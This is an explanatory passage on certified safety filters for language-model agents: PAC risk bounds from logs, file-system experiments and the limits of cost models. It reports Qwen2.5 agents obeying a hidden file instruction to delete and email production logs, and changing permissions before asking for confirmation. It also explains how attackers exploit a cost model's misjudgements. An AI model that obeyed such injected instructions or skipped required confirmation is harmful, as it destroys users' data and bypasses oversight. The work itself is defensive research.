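The transition probabilities come from logs of earlier runs. For each pair of a state and an action, the engineer first lists every next state that is possible. The method then takes the first n logged results for that pair and calculates how often each next state occurred. The true probabilities probably differ somewhat from these frequencies, so the method considers every distribution over the listed states whose absolute differences from them add up to at most

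β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of listed next states, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible result, and δ is the permitted probability that the true distribution lies outside this range for at least one pair. The factor 2ᵏ − 2 counts the groups of next states whose frequency could be misleading, excluding the empty group and the group of all k states.

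With 1,000 samples, three possible next states, 50 pairs and δ = 0.05, the fraction inside the logarithm is 6 × 50 / 0.05 = 6,000. Its logarithm is about 8.7, so β = √(0.002 × 8.7), or about 0.13. Moving some probability from one state to another changes two entries, so the method allows for an error of up to half of β, or 0.066, in the probability of harm.

The engineer must choose n before examining the logs. Otherwise the sample size could depend on the results, for example, if the developers stopped using an action after its first failure. If a pair has fewer than n samples, the method allows every distribution over its listed next states, including one in which the worst state is certain.

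### The worst agent in the worst environment

Let V̄ₜ(s) be the highest possible risk from state s with t calls left. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. For any other state, V̄₀(s) = 0 and

V̄ₜ(s) = maxₐ max_q Σₛ′ q(s′) · V̄ₜ₋₁(s′)

The first maximum is over every action the filter allows, and the second is over every distribution q that the method has not ruled out. The earlier formula for pₙ took a minimum over actions because it described the safest policy, but this one takes a maximum because nobody knows what the agent will do.

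Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent behind the filter has a risk above V̄_T(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The result also covers agents that use the whole transcript or choose at random. A new language model therefore requires no new calculation, as long as the tools respond the same way to every model. The horizon must be fixed, because no PAC guarantee exists for the same rule without a time limit.

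The guarantee can require many samples. Suppose that an action led to "saved" 900 times, to "unsaved" 100 times and never to "violated", but "violated" is on the list of possible next states. In the worst case, the probability of "violated" is then 0.066. If the agent can repeat the action ten times under the same conditions, the bound rises to about 0.49, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 166,000 samples. If the engineer can show that the action never leads to "violated" and remove it from the list, the risk from this action drops to zero. However, wrongly omitting a possible next state invalidates the guarantee.

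Baheri and Wei construct a filter by allowing every action, then forbidding one action at a time, preferring those that reduce the bound most and that a competent agent rarely needs. They stop when the bound is within the risk budget. The procedure always succeeds, because a filter that allows only HALT has a risk of zero.

They first tested the method on a grid with known probabilities, where the agent had to go round a dangerous block in 16 moves. From 12,000 logged runs, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 0.072, within the risk budget of 0.10. The exact risk for the worst allowed agent was 0.009. In 100 repetitions with new logs, the exact risk never exceeded the certified risk. But the filter forbade half of all available actions, and would have forbidden only a quarter if the method could have used every logged sample.

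### Hazards absent from the logs

A second test used a simulated file system. Four facts recorded whether the agent was in a protected folder, could write files, had received confirmation and had issued a destructive call. The 4,000 logged runs came from a competent scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs, with a risk budget of 0.05:

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile agent | Actions forbidden |
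|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certifies only the logged agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids actions seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The first filter treats events that never occurred as impossible, so it allows the dangerous actions. Baheri and Wei's filter assumes the worst about actions with too little data, but blocks them only where they might lead to harm. It therefore blocks far fewer actions than the filter that blocks everything rare.

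The risk bound can account for a hazard that is missing from the logs, but only if the lists of possible next states include it. In this test, a single permitted action that might cause harm directly would add roughly 0.03 to the bound, even with 4,000 samples and no observed failures. A certified risk of 0.00 therefore suggests that the filter left no such action easy to reach. The filter probably worked much like an automaton shield, relying mostly on the lists. The certified risk would have been just as low if the engineer's lists had omitted a danger like the Windows junctions.

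Baheri and Wei then placed seven agents behind a filter built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent itself. The other six were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, with each size run at two randomness settings. Each agent did 150 runs, for a total of 1,050. In 39 of each agent's runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out by email.

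Between 0 and 84.7 per cent of each agent's runs ended in harm without the filter, but none of the 1,050 runs with it did. With 95 per cent confidence, each agent's failure rate with the filter is therefore at most about 2 per cent, and the average across agents is at most 0.29 per cent. In the less random setting, the 7-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in 31 of 39 attacked runs without the filter. The filter blocked every attempt, and the model still completed 55 per cent of its tasks.

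For the 3-billion-parameter model, the filter raised the completion rate from 3 to 39 per cent. This model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and prompted the model again, it often asked. The smallest model, in the less random setting, kept trying the forbidden change until the run was halted, so it was safe but never completed the task. The models were small and faced only one kind of attack. A stronger model might find a harmful action that the four facts do not describe.

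### The price of imperfect facts

The calculation also relies on the Markov property, which would not hold if, for example, backups usually failed after the user had mentioned a full disk but no fact recorded the mention.

Baheri and Wei let η be the largest difference between the next-state distributions for two transcripts with the same facts, measured in the same way as β. Allowing for this difference raises the certified risk by at most

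Tη / 2

To look for such differences, they tested whether the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. They found no significant dependence in the file system. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven pairs with enough data. The test can therefore reveal a missing fact but cannot prove that none is missing.

Even a small η can produce a large surcharge. The largest difference in the complete file-system model was 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. If it were real, the surcharge at T = 10 could reach 0.4, eight times the risk budget. Keeping the surcharge below 0.01 requires η below 0.002, and measuring a difference that small would take millions of samples per pair, so the engineer has to justify the choice of facts mainly from knowledge of the tools.

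### Cost limits on generated text

Some harms, such as abuse or dangerous instructions, are in the text itself, so no list of tool calls captures them. One can still treat text generation as an MDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The transitions are therefore known exactly, and the main uncertainty is about the cost. The cost usually comes from a cost model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score how harmful a text is.

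Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then uses the Lagrangian method to maximise reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, it can miss rare disasters.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies a limit to each response instead. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and tracks a safety budget during generation, much as Sauté RL does for robots. If the penalty for exceeding the budget is large enough, the optimal solution almost surely stays within it, but only as measured by the cost model.

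To see how much the cost model's errors matter, consider a simple filter that generates responses until the cost model accepts one. Suppose the cost model accepts every harmless response but also 5 per cent of the harmful ones. If 10 per cent of the language model's responses are harmful, the harmful share of accepted responses is

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0055

or about one in 180, although every accepted response meets the limit according to the cost model. If an attacker finds a prompt for which 90 per cent of the responses are harmful, the share rises to 31 per cent. It could be higher still if the attacker also looks for wording that the cost model tends to misjudge.
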